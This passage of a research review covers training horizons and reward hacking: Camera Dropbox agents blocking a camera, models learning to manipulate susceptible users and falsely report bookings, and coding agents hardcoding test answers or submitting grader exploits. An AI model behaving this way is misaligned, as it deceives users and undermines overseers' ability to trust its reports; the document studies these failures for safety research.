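The exact approval came from a program that had access to the true score and a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer has. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, published in March 2026, the independent researcher Nathan Heath replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimates the probability that an action in a given situation belongs to an episode with the intended ending, and another estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

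| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Full-horizon, original run | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| One-step, exact approval, original run | 0% | 99.9% |
| One-step, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the top two rows come from data that the Google DeepMind team released, so they confirm the original results but are not a fresh replication. In the bottom row, which is new, the agent never hacked, but it also failed to get a box into the hole in about 88% of episodes.

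This result is weak evidence that safety requires a large loss of ability, because the agent had hardly trained. Its run lasted 1,536 steps, and the longest in the study lasted 3,072, compared with about a million in the original. At 50 steps per episode, 3,072 steps are about 61 full-length episodes. An agent that can rarely push one box into the hole is unlikely to discover how to block a camera and push in two. Heath raises this possibility and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Most settings also had only one run. A useful check would be to give full-horizon training the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, the 0% couldn't be attributed to approval.

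The learned approval has another weakness that longer training wouldn't remove. Someone must label past episodes as hacks to train the hacking classifier, so the overseer learns only from hacks that people have recognized. One-step training appeals to safety researchers mainly because it might prevent hacks that nobody can recognize.

### How much ability a short horizon costs

In principle, a one-step agent can perform as well as a long-horizon one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the one-step agent is optimal if the approval for an action equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy. The immediate reward plus that approval is then the optimal Q-value, so the agent chooses actions greedily on Q, as did the agent that waited for the 10 points in the first section's coin task.

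The theorem applies to whatever reward the designer has supplied, including a wrong one. In Camera Dropbox, if the approval came from perfect foresight about the reward the agent receives, a one-step agent would block the camera, because that plan earns 1.87 points. The agents in the experiment stayed safe because the researchers computed the approval from the true score, under which a second box is a mistake. Longer-horizon agents hacked despite this approval, so safety here required both the short horizon and the overseer's better knowledge.

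Another theorem requires less of the overseer. Suppose the approval equals the value of the next state if a certain expert took over from there. Then, by the policy improvement theorem, the one-step agent does at least as well as the expert. An agent that only imitated the expert could at best match the expert's performance.

An invented game shows how far this guarantee goes. The expert always opens with move A, and the values of three openings are as follows:

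| Opening | Value if the expert continues | Value with the best continuation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 20 |

An imitator plays A and earns 6. A one-step agent trained on the expert's values plays B and earns at least 8, perhaps 9 if it also improves on the expert's later moves. A full-horizon agent plays C and earns 20. The one-step agent misses C because the expert wouldn't know how to follow it up, so C looks like a bad move.

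AlphaGo's Move 37, the apparent blunder from the first section, was an opening of type C. Its advantage appeared only many moves later, too late for a one-step learner to credit the move. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain an action before the overseer rates it, which might help the overseer recognize some brilliant moves. However, this also gives the agent a reason to make its explanations persuasive, whether or not they are true.

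A one-step agent can still outperform humans, because it can choose the best available action more consistently than any person, and small improvements at each step can add up. But it can't easily learn a plan whose early steps look worthless to the overseer.

In Go, where the score is exact, giving up Move 37 would be a pure loss. In other settings, the 20 points for opening C may be an error in the score. Suppose C is worth either 20 or −20. It is then a better choice than a safe 8 from opening B only if the chance that the 20 is real exceeds 70%. If the bad outcome is −1,000, that chance must exceed 98.8%. A short horizon is therefore easiest to justify where a wrong score could do great damage.

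### When a longer horizon does worse

The dial doesn't always work smoothly. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which looking two steps ahead is far worse than looking one step ahead. An agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, each three steps long, and has no further choices to make. The one-step agent takes the upper path and ends with 91 points, while the two-step agent takes the lower path and ends with −91. The following rewards would produce this result:

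| Path | Rewards | Total after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

The one-step agent does well only because the path with the better start also happens to have the better end. Planning over all three steps would also give 91, and a full-horizon planner can never do worse on the supplied reward than a shorter-sighted one. However, a designer can't assume that each extra step of foresight between one step and the full horizon improves performance.

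A six-step horizon may also fail to prevent some hacks longer than six steps. In Camera Dropbox, there could be a starting position where the quickest way to score a box takes 6 steps and happens to leave the other box in front of the camera, while every other way takes much longer. An agent with no approval and a six-step horizon would take the quick route to get the first point. If the remaining box is then 6 steps from going in, the second point is within its horizon, and the agent finishes a 12-step hack that it never planned as a whole.

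The researchers worry less about such accidents than about a search for hacks, because a long plan that looks good to the overseer but is secretly harmful should be hard to find by chance. That seems reasonable for elaborate schemes, but it is less reassuring for a hack like this one, where the set-up is also a sensible way to do the job.

### Where the approval comes from

Since a one-step agent gets its foresight from approval, much depends on how the overseer produces it. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, listed here from the safest to the least safe:

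| How the overseer judges a step | What the agent can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally | Steps the overseer could build on | Many good plans are lost |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Plans the overseer can follow but couldn't carry out | A useless step may look useful |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Plans the predictor understands | The predictor may foresee the reward from a hack without mentioning the hack |
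| Actually finishes the task and checks the reward | Steps that work in the overseer's hands | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Whatever works in the simulator | So do hacks that the simulator allows |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Everything full-horizon training can find | The same hacks as in full-horizon training |

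They expect that the overseer should usually predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have devised or carried out. Their language-model experiments used approval based on such predictions.

A stronger predictor can lead the overseer to approve reward hacks without understanding them. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary's tone gives away the applicant's nationality. Because the score rewarded discrimination, they would correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it was expected to score well. Likewise, a market that forecast the Camera Dropbox reward would put a high price on blocking the camera. Traders earn money by predicting the reward correctly, so they have no reason to object to a hack.

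When the overseer finishes the task, the agent can exploit the person or model that finishes it, as it exploited the frozen model in the loan experiment. Further down the table, approval becomes a slower way to compute the return that full-horizon training already uses.

The order is a reasoned guess, and the researchers left testing it in a realistic setting to others. Heath tried, but his trials didn't include approval from an overseer who finishes the task or approval based on a simulated ending.

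### Can approval carry all the foresight?

The main objections to one-step training date from 2020, well before these experiments. Critics argued that it requires too much of the overseer. To train AlphaGo, its developers needed only a program that could recognize a win. The critics estimated that the project would have taken years or decades longer if it had needed an overseer who understood the long-term value of every move. In open-ended work, an overseer would have to foresee every mechanism that the agent should learn to use.

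They also doubted that the overseer's effort would buy any safety. For every approval function M, there is a reward function R that makes the same behavior optimal for a far-sighted agent:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In the coin task without discounting, correct approval is 1 for taking the coin, 10 for waiting and 10 for collecting the prize afterward. The formula gives waiting a reward of 10 − 10 = 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, which recovers the original rewards. The critics asked why one kind of training should be safer than the other if both can reward identical behavior.

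Defenders replied that people make different mistakes with each. Suppose the overseer correctly sees no benefit in waiting and scores it 0, but would wrongly score the next action 10. The formula then gives waiting a reward of 0 − 10 = −10 and the next action a reward of 10. A far-sighted agent gains nothing overall from waiting, so it takes the coin, as the one-step agent does. They agree only because the formula added a 10-point penalty that cancels the later error. A designer who wrote the rewards directly and didn't know about the error would have no reason to include that penalty.

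Camera Dropbox supports the defenders on this point. Its designers mistakenly rewarded every box, which is a natural way to write the rule, and full-horizon training turned that small mistake into a plan to disable the camera. The mathematical equivalence is correct, but it doesn't describe the rewards people are likely to write.

#### Hidden plans and manipulated overseers

The critics also raised a worry discussed in the first section, that one-step training may still produce a system that plans far ahead, since an agent can predict approval better by working out distant consequences itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in his report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training. He argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even if the episodes are short.

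The experiments so far don't settle this. Models in the tool-choosing task became short-sighted under one-step training, but their scores left out later consequences, so looking further ahead could not have improved them. The Camera Dropbox agents were lookup tables and small networks with no capacity for goals in this sense. Defenders of one-step training largely concede the point and base their argument on what training rewards.

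The critics' hardest case concerns manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer rates each paragraph by how well it will serve the finished book. The agent plans to spread pro-AI propaganda across many later paragraphs. To judge the opening, the overseer predicts the rest in detail and is persuaded by the propaganda in that prediction. The overseer then rates the opening more highly, although the agent has not yet written any propaganda.

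An overseer who predicted only the outline would avoid this problem, but might then be unable to recognize good plans. The critics give the example of building a rocket, where the overseer must know months ahead why the agent needs a particular kind of bolt. They concluded that an overseer with enough foresight to train a highly capable agent would also have enough foresight to be manipulated, so one-step training is either unsafe or uncompetitive.

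Defenders answered that the overseer could be more capable than the agent. For example, a person could work with several copies of the AI system and spend far longer on each judgment than the agent spends on each action. The agent could then be better than any unaided human while remaining weaker than its overseer. Defenders also argued that people often judge actions by habits and rules learned over time, not only by predicting results. The critics doubted that such rules would be enough for tasks that require new strategies.

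#### What the experiments say about the objections

The frozen-model test confirmed the critics' concern that the danger moves into the approver when approval is based on outcomes. But in the same task, approval that didn't depend on outcomes was enough, even though it came from a monitor that checked for only one narrow problem.

The evidence on ability is mixed. The language models' programs improved under one-step training, but the model could learn to write good code from the second step's reward, so the approval didn't need to supply much foresight. Camera Dropbox required more foresight from the approval, and there the one-step agent became unreliable as the approval got noisier. The benchmark study of random play is somewhat encouraging, since even a random policy's long-run values were often a good enough guide. But a program computed those values by examining every possible state,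 which no overseer can do in open-ended work.

The critics also thought that agents would rarely stumble on ways to tamper with their own training, so an agent that did tamper would probably have done so intentionally. The full-horizon network in Camera Dropbox learned to block the camera by trial and error and did so in 91.5% of episodes, without anything that could count as intent. The critics had in mind the well-protected code of a training system, which is much harder to reach than a camera in a 16-cell grid. Their argument may hold for that code, but it is no reason to be less concerned about sensors and tests that an agent handles in its ordinary work.

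The propaganda case remains untested because none of the overseers in these experiments had to imagine what the agent would write next. They rated a set of tests, looked for mentions of nationality, or read a value from a table.

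## Recommenders and chat assistants that influence their users

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles people see on a platform, and its score is usually their engagement, such as clicks, likes or viewing time. What the system shows people can also change their tastes, which is called an induced preference shift. A recommender can therefore raise its score by finding things its users like or by making its users easier to please. Chat assistants trained on their users' reactions can do the same.

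### When changing someone's tastes pays

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the incentive with a user called Bob. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one a recommender shows him scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at 100. Clickbait works the other way round. In an invented example, a clickbait article earns 3 points at once but makes the user trust the platform less, so each later article earns 1 point instead of 2. The totals depend on how many steps the system counts:

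| Steps counted | Conspiracy theories | Doing nothing | Clickbait first | Sound articles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 | 12 | 20 |

A one-step system does not influence Bob, but a system that optimizes over three or more steps converts him. The effect reverses with clickbait, where the one-step system causes harm that a longer horizon prevents. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

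They also prove a general result for tasks in which a person can have one of two sets of tastes and the system can permanently switch them from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. Switching causes a one-time loss of at most C in score, but the system then earns g more per step than it would have without switching, so it recovers the loss after about C/g steps. The result holds whether or not the person would have wanted the change.

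Some kinds of influence take several steps, so a system trained on a shorter horizon can't discover them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that shortening the horizon removes some incentives to influence people but creates others, and that no horizon removes all of them.

A one-step system can also change people without any incentive to do so. If a user likes crime stories slightly more than anything else, the system keeps showing crime stories, and the user's interest in them may grow, even though the system gets no credit for that growth.

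The timing of the judgment matters as much as the horizon. If Bob scores the first conspiracy theory after it has converted him, he gives it 100 instead of −100, and even a one-step system will show it to him. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary chatbot training similar, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

The paper compares eight rules for whose judgment should count, such as Bob's original tastes, his tastes at each moment, or the tastes he would have developed without the system. Each rule either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids nearly everything. Judging by Bob's original tastes would protect him from conspiracy theories, but the same rule would hold people to views they had good reason to abandon. The most cautious rule allows only behavior that every possible version of the person prefers to having no system, so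 in Bob's case the system could only do nothing.

### A simulated recommender

In an earlier simulation, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the current step and another to maximize it over the long run. The simulated users followed a model from economics in which people gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who had them.

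The researchers scored each recommender's choices against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random content. The last set roughly approximates the tastes users would have without a recommender. The researchers then trained two more recommenders to maximize the sum of the three scores, which penalizes shifts away from the original or random-content tastes.

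| Judged by | One-step, engagement only | Long-run, engagement only | One-step, all three | Long-run, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random content | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

When engagement was the only goal, the long-run recommender got 31% more of it than the one-step recommender but did worse on the other two measures. The users started with similar tastes, and it moved them far from those tastes and clustered them around a different point. Judged by the users' original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The one-step recommender also pushed users in that direction, but less strongly.

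With the fuller objective, the long-run recommender had the highest sum, 16.05, because avoiding a shift in users' tastes also takes foresight. A one-step system doesn't account for how today's recommendations will change tomorrow's tastes, even if its score penalizes the change once it has happened. The result is partly expected, since the long-run recommender was optimizing that sum, and it doesn't show that the sum is the right measure of what users want.

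A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers fitted a model of the users to recorded choices and trained recommenders on that model. The long-run recommender with the fuller objective still reached a true sum of 15.52. The model ranked it correctly above the engagement-only recommender trained in the same way, but overestimated the latter's sum at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

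The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which shifting users' tastes would be rewarded, so the results don't show how often real platforms do this. Real people's tastes also depend on much more than what a platform shows them.

### Selection outside the training loop

A developer who sets the discount factor to 0 may still end up with a system that sacrifices present reward for future reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In their version, an agent plays against its own previous move:

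| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A one-step learner should therefore defect every time, even though constant defection averages −0.5 per step and constant cooperation averages 0. The rewards have the same structure as those of the button in the first section's thought experiment, but here the agent is a single adjustable number that can't reason about its predecessors.

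Ordinary one-step learners almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often came to cooperate. Each learner still updated itself on immediate reward alone, but the outer loop compared learners whose scores already reflected their earlier moves. A steady cooperator scores 0 and a steady defector −0.5, so the outer loop copied the cooperators.

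To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the outer loop with one that maximized the total reward over the last few steps. Cooperation appeared only when that total covered more than one step. They found the same pattern in a prediction task, where an inaccurate guess at one step made the next target easier to predict.

A second cause did not require an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 estimates the average immediate reward for each move. A learner tends to repeat its moves, so most of its experience of each move comes right after it has made the same move. Its reward estimate for cooperation can then be as high as its estimate for defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, and in longer runs cooperation lasted for 50,000 steps. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and without them the learner always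 defected.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so cooperating no longer helps it survive selection. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary one-step learners. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also fixed Q-learning in every run.

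Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service where showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned only to predict the next click. With the outer loop, it became accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop had changed their audiences more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping had little effect on these shifts. As readers in different copies of the service developed different interests, a recommender that suited one copy no longer suited the next.

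Companies also run outer loops. If a platform tests several one-step recommenders for a month each and keeps the one with the most engagement, it may select the one that changed its users the most. The forum essay *Non-myopia stories* makes a similar point about the many settings engineers adjust by trial and error. It adds that such selection is probably weaker than population-based training and that its effect needs testing.

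The essay's other routes to far-sighted behavior have less direct support. The first section covered two of them, simple goals and agents that expect each other to reason alike. A language model might also imitate a far-sighted person, or a model with the wrong goal might behave well to keep training from changing that goal, which makes sense only if it cares about what happens later. The essay supports all of these with arguments alone. The remaining route is a score that already estimates distant consequences. The one-step agents in Camera Dropbox provide evidence for this route, because they carried out plans of several steps by following approval that already took later consequences into account.

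### Looking ahead in a conversation

A longer horizon has clear benefits in conversation. A good teacher may spend a turn finding out how a student likes to learn, but a rater who judges that turn alone may prefer a direct explanation. Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore trained models on comparisons between whole conversations.

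Their main test paired a teacher model with a simulated student whose preferred way of learning the teacher didn't know. Google's Gemini Ultra compared finished lessons, and the researchers fitted smaller models to its choices. They trained some teachers on ratings of single turns and others on comparisons of whole lessons. Gemini Ultra then judged 1,000 new lessons from each:

| Method trained on whole lessons | Preferred over single-turn training, small model | Preferred over single-turn training, larger model |
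|---|---|---|
| Maximizing a learned score | 55% | 82% |
| Learning directly from comparisons | 72% | More than 90% |

The small model had 770 million parameters and the larger one 3 billion. The second method compares the model's current lessons against each other, so the standard rises as the model improves.

The researchers also tried to build foresight into the score for a single turn. They compared two possible turns by continuing the lesson from each and judging which finished lesson was better. Teachers trained on these scores still lost about 60% of comparisons with teachers trained on whole lessons. One explanation they offer is that the scores reflect how lessons continued under the old policy, so they become outdated as the teacher changes. In effect, training on these scores made one round of improvement using the old policy's values, while training on whole lessons kept revising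 the values as the teacher changed.

Gemini Ultra supplied the labels and judged the results, so the test could detect exploitation of the smaller fitted models but not of flaws in Gemini's own judgment. No people took part. The researchers also trained a simulated car dealer to get the highest possible price from a simulated customer. The same algorithms worked there, although the goal was to influence the customer at the customer's expense.

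Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a different method to train an assistant that asks useful questions. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is the average quality of the resulting conversations:

score of reply = E[R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)]

R = task success − length penalty + rating of the interaction

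In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a complete program, although it was based on several wrong assumptions about what the user wanted. The look-ahead score strongly favored a reply that asked the user about those points first, because the simulated conversation then ended with a correct program.

The trained assistant, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, outperformed an untrained version instructed to ask questions, with success rates of 13% versus 11% in programming and 16.5% versus 12.5% in mathematics. Both comparisons mix the effect of the horizon with the effect of training. A better test, on document editing, varied only the number of future turns counted when scoring a reply. Counting one to three future turns produced better documents and shorter conversations than scoring only the immediate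 reply with the same formula, and counting two gave the best balance between quality and computation.

In a study with 201 people, users of CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied with the result and spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model. CollabLLM also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

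Each reply receives only its own score, so in one sense this is one-step training. But the score comes from a simulated outcome, which puts it near the riskier end of Farquhar and colleagues' list of ways to produce approval. The assistant can raise its score by steering the simulated user. The danger is limited because task success doesn't depend on the user's opinion. A program measures it by comparing the final document or answer with a fixed reference. The interaction rating has no fixed reference, though the length penalty discourages the assistant from dragging conversations out. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether their training encouraged manipulation.

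### Learning which users to manipulate

When the user does supply the score, training can go badly wrong within one or two turns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they made the replies in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and those in the lowest-rated sixteenth less likely. There were four settings:

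| Setting | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Users tempted by a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Questions about politics | 1 | To agree with extreme views |
| A booking tool that always fails | 2 | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Users unsure about a risky activity | 2 | To play down the risks so that the user would try it |

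In the first setting, the model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work to sell was only borrowing, and advised her on how to avoid getting caught. The model learned this behavior in only a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family also learned harmful behavior.

It may seem unrealistic that every user would reward such advice. The researchers therefore made only 2% of users in the first setting susceptible, and described their character in notes the model could read. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Some invented ratings show why. Suppose that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8:

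| Policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Give everyone honest advice | 7.94 |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 8.02 |

Targeting susceptible users raises the average score by only 0.08, but the score includes no penalty for doing so. An average measure of harm would also hardly change. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training.

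The model learned to identify susceptible users by their favorite color when that was all that distinguished them from other users, so the clue didn't need to describe their character. In another version, half the users were susceptible and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

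#### How much did the horizon matter?

A one-step horizon was enough to produce serious harm in the first two settings. These cases are an extreme form of the single-reply sycophancy seen in the GPT-4o update, except that here the model also selected its targets.

The two-turn settings credited every reply with the average rating of the whole conversation. In the last setting, simulated users who tried the risky activity had a good experience and then tended to rate the assistant's later replies more highly. The first reply shared the credit for those higher ratings, which created an incentive that one-step training would have removed by crediting it only with the first rating. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, and they didn't train a one-step version for comparison. A shorter horizon would not remove the incentive to lie about a booking, because a false report of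 success can earn a good rating at once.

A second turn also made targeting easier. When the opening message gave only faint clues about the user, the model had trouble distinguishing the groups in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. The extra turn gave the model more information and also let training reward a first reply for eliciting it. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

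Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The result is therefore weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

#### Attempts to prevent it

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

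Another language model then screened the conversations before each round of training and removed those it classified as harmful. This helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about its bookings and instead raised doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The screening model often missed this. As in the apple world, using a detector in the training loop left the incentive in place and favored behavior the detector couldn't detect.

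All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings to bring out manipulation, so the experiments can't show how common it would be among real users. But the 2% result means that a small share of susceptible users would be enough to create the incentive.

### User feedback in working products

Evidence from a chatbot with real users supports some of these concerns. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or click thumbs-up. The predictions largely agreed with the ordinary reward model about which chatbot versions were better, but the paper found them too easy to exploit as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

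Crediting each reply only with its own clicks made the chatbot less useful and more sycophantic. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and clicked thumbs-up on the final answer that it made possible, so a model fitted to the clicks scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the model scored flattery highly too. The developers now use the model's predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, and report that this prevents overoptimization.

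Other researchers are making it much easier to train recommenders on engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how a user will react to an item, given the user's last 150 interactions. Its data come from the logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform and include likes, shares, favorites, dislikes and comments. Developers can train a recommender on such a simulator without trying anything on real people. They could also use it to predict how a new recommender would change its users' tastes before they release it, a check that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022.

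## Coding agents on long tasks

The chat assistants in these experiments were trained on conversations of a few turns. Coding agents can take hundreds of steps on one job, reading and editing files and running tests until they decide the work is finished.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. It estimates that time for each task, then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures to find the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles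 about every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

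According to METR's June 2026 progress report, agents do best where progress is easy to verify. In software, that usually means a program can run tests, and the agent then tries to raise its score on those tests.

### How long the training episodes are

METR's time horizon does not measure how far ahead rewards counted during training. Published research on smaller agents gives some figures for this, measured in turns, where one turn is a command from the model and the result it receives.

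*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) limits training attempts to 60 turns but allows 150 in testing. Each update requires several attempts at the same task, so longer attempts would take more compute. *FC-SWE* (2026) sets limits of 100 turns and 30 minutes. One training run in *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took 455,362 turns over 9,600 attempts, an average of about 47 per attempt.

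These episodes are short, but Cui and colleagues, like DeepSeek, give every step in an attempt the same credit, based on how the attempt's final result compares with those of other attempts at the task. If a passing attempt cheated, the steps that prepared the cheat receive that credit too.

Less is known about the largest models. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers might train over "a week or a month at most". The host, Wiblin, gives a week as the present limit in his summary of the episode. At the pace of Cui and colleagues' agents, about 6.7 seconds per turn, even a week would allow about 90,000 turns.

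### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Weco AI, examined what agents build when tests are the only check on their work. Its 30 programming tasks ranged from a small data-reading program to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the written instructions required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test would use both in one query.

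The researchers measure reward hacking by the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible tests passed (%) − hidden tests passed (%)

One database program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with task size, measured by the length of a reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines.

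Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation, however, and the long tasks also had fewer visible tests relative to their size. They averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines of code, or one per 844 lines, while the short tasks averaged 53 for 5,100 lines, or one per 96. This sparser testing may account for some of the growth in the gap.

The gap also includes unintentional failures. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent built features that worked alone but not together. A programmer who tried hard but lacked the skill would leave the same gap. Adding visible tests for combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent had lacked guidance on that task. Adding such tests on a compiler task raised the gap by 25 points.

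The clearest exploit also came from the compiler task. An agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the answers to the visible tests instead of compiling anything, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts selected the later version because its visible score was higher. This is greedy selection on a flawed score, the same mechanism that makes best-of-n choose bad replies, and it required no long-horizon training.

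### Exploits that take many steps

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate exploits in longer runs. Their 20 tasks included rewriting large programs in another language and building working copies of web services. They estimated that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and gave the agents 2 to 10 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software tried every task five times, for 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks.

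The researchers then used a language model to help audit the record of each run. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step toward an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work designed to get past the grader. Attempts occurred on 15 of the 20 tasks, and several took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one run, the agent decided after about 25 steps that it could not feasibly do the task honestly and began planning around the grader. Attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

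None of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward. Before release, the researchers had used other agents, rather than human attackers, to search the tasks for weaknesses, and had fixed 12. But the audit can miss an exploit that leaves no trace, so the exploit rates are lower bounds, and the finding that no exploit earned reward covers only those the audit identified.

Models differed widely on the same tasks. Among those with 200 runs each, GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, Kimi K2.6 in 5.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. A long task is evidently not enough to make an agent cheat. The software around the model also mattered. In a subset of failed runs, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 24% with another. Because the model was the same, its training horizon can't explain that difference.

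### Task length is not optimization horizon

Both studies tested models that were already trained, and varied the length of the task. They did not vary the optimization horizon, which is set during training and can differ from task length. For example, a model trained one reply at a time can work on a task for 500 steps.

Longer tasks would produce more exploits even if the training horizon made no difference. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of starting an exploit at each step, however it was trained, it will start at least one in about 5% of 50-step tasks and 39% of 500-step tasks. Long tasks also tend to be harder, which makes solving them honestly less attractive.

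The length of an exploit also doesn't show whether long-horizon training caused it. A capable model can work out a 40-step plan during the task, using general skills it acquired elsewhere. Training may also have rewarded such plans, since 40 steps would fit inside a 60-turn episode. The test-writing experiment with MONA isolated the effect of the horizon, but the hack in that experiment took only two steps.

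To separate the two on long tasks, researchers could start with several copies of one model and train them on the same coding tasks, with the same test scores and the same approval from an overseer. The only difference would be how many turns of later reward count toward each action: none, 5, 20 or the whole episode. They would then give every copy both short and long tasks, and measure exploits with hidden tests and an audit of each run. Some invented exploit rates show what they would look for:

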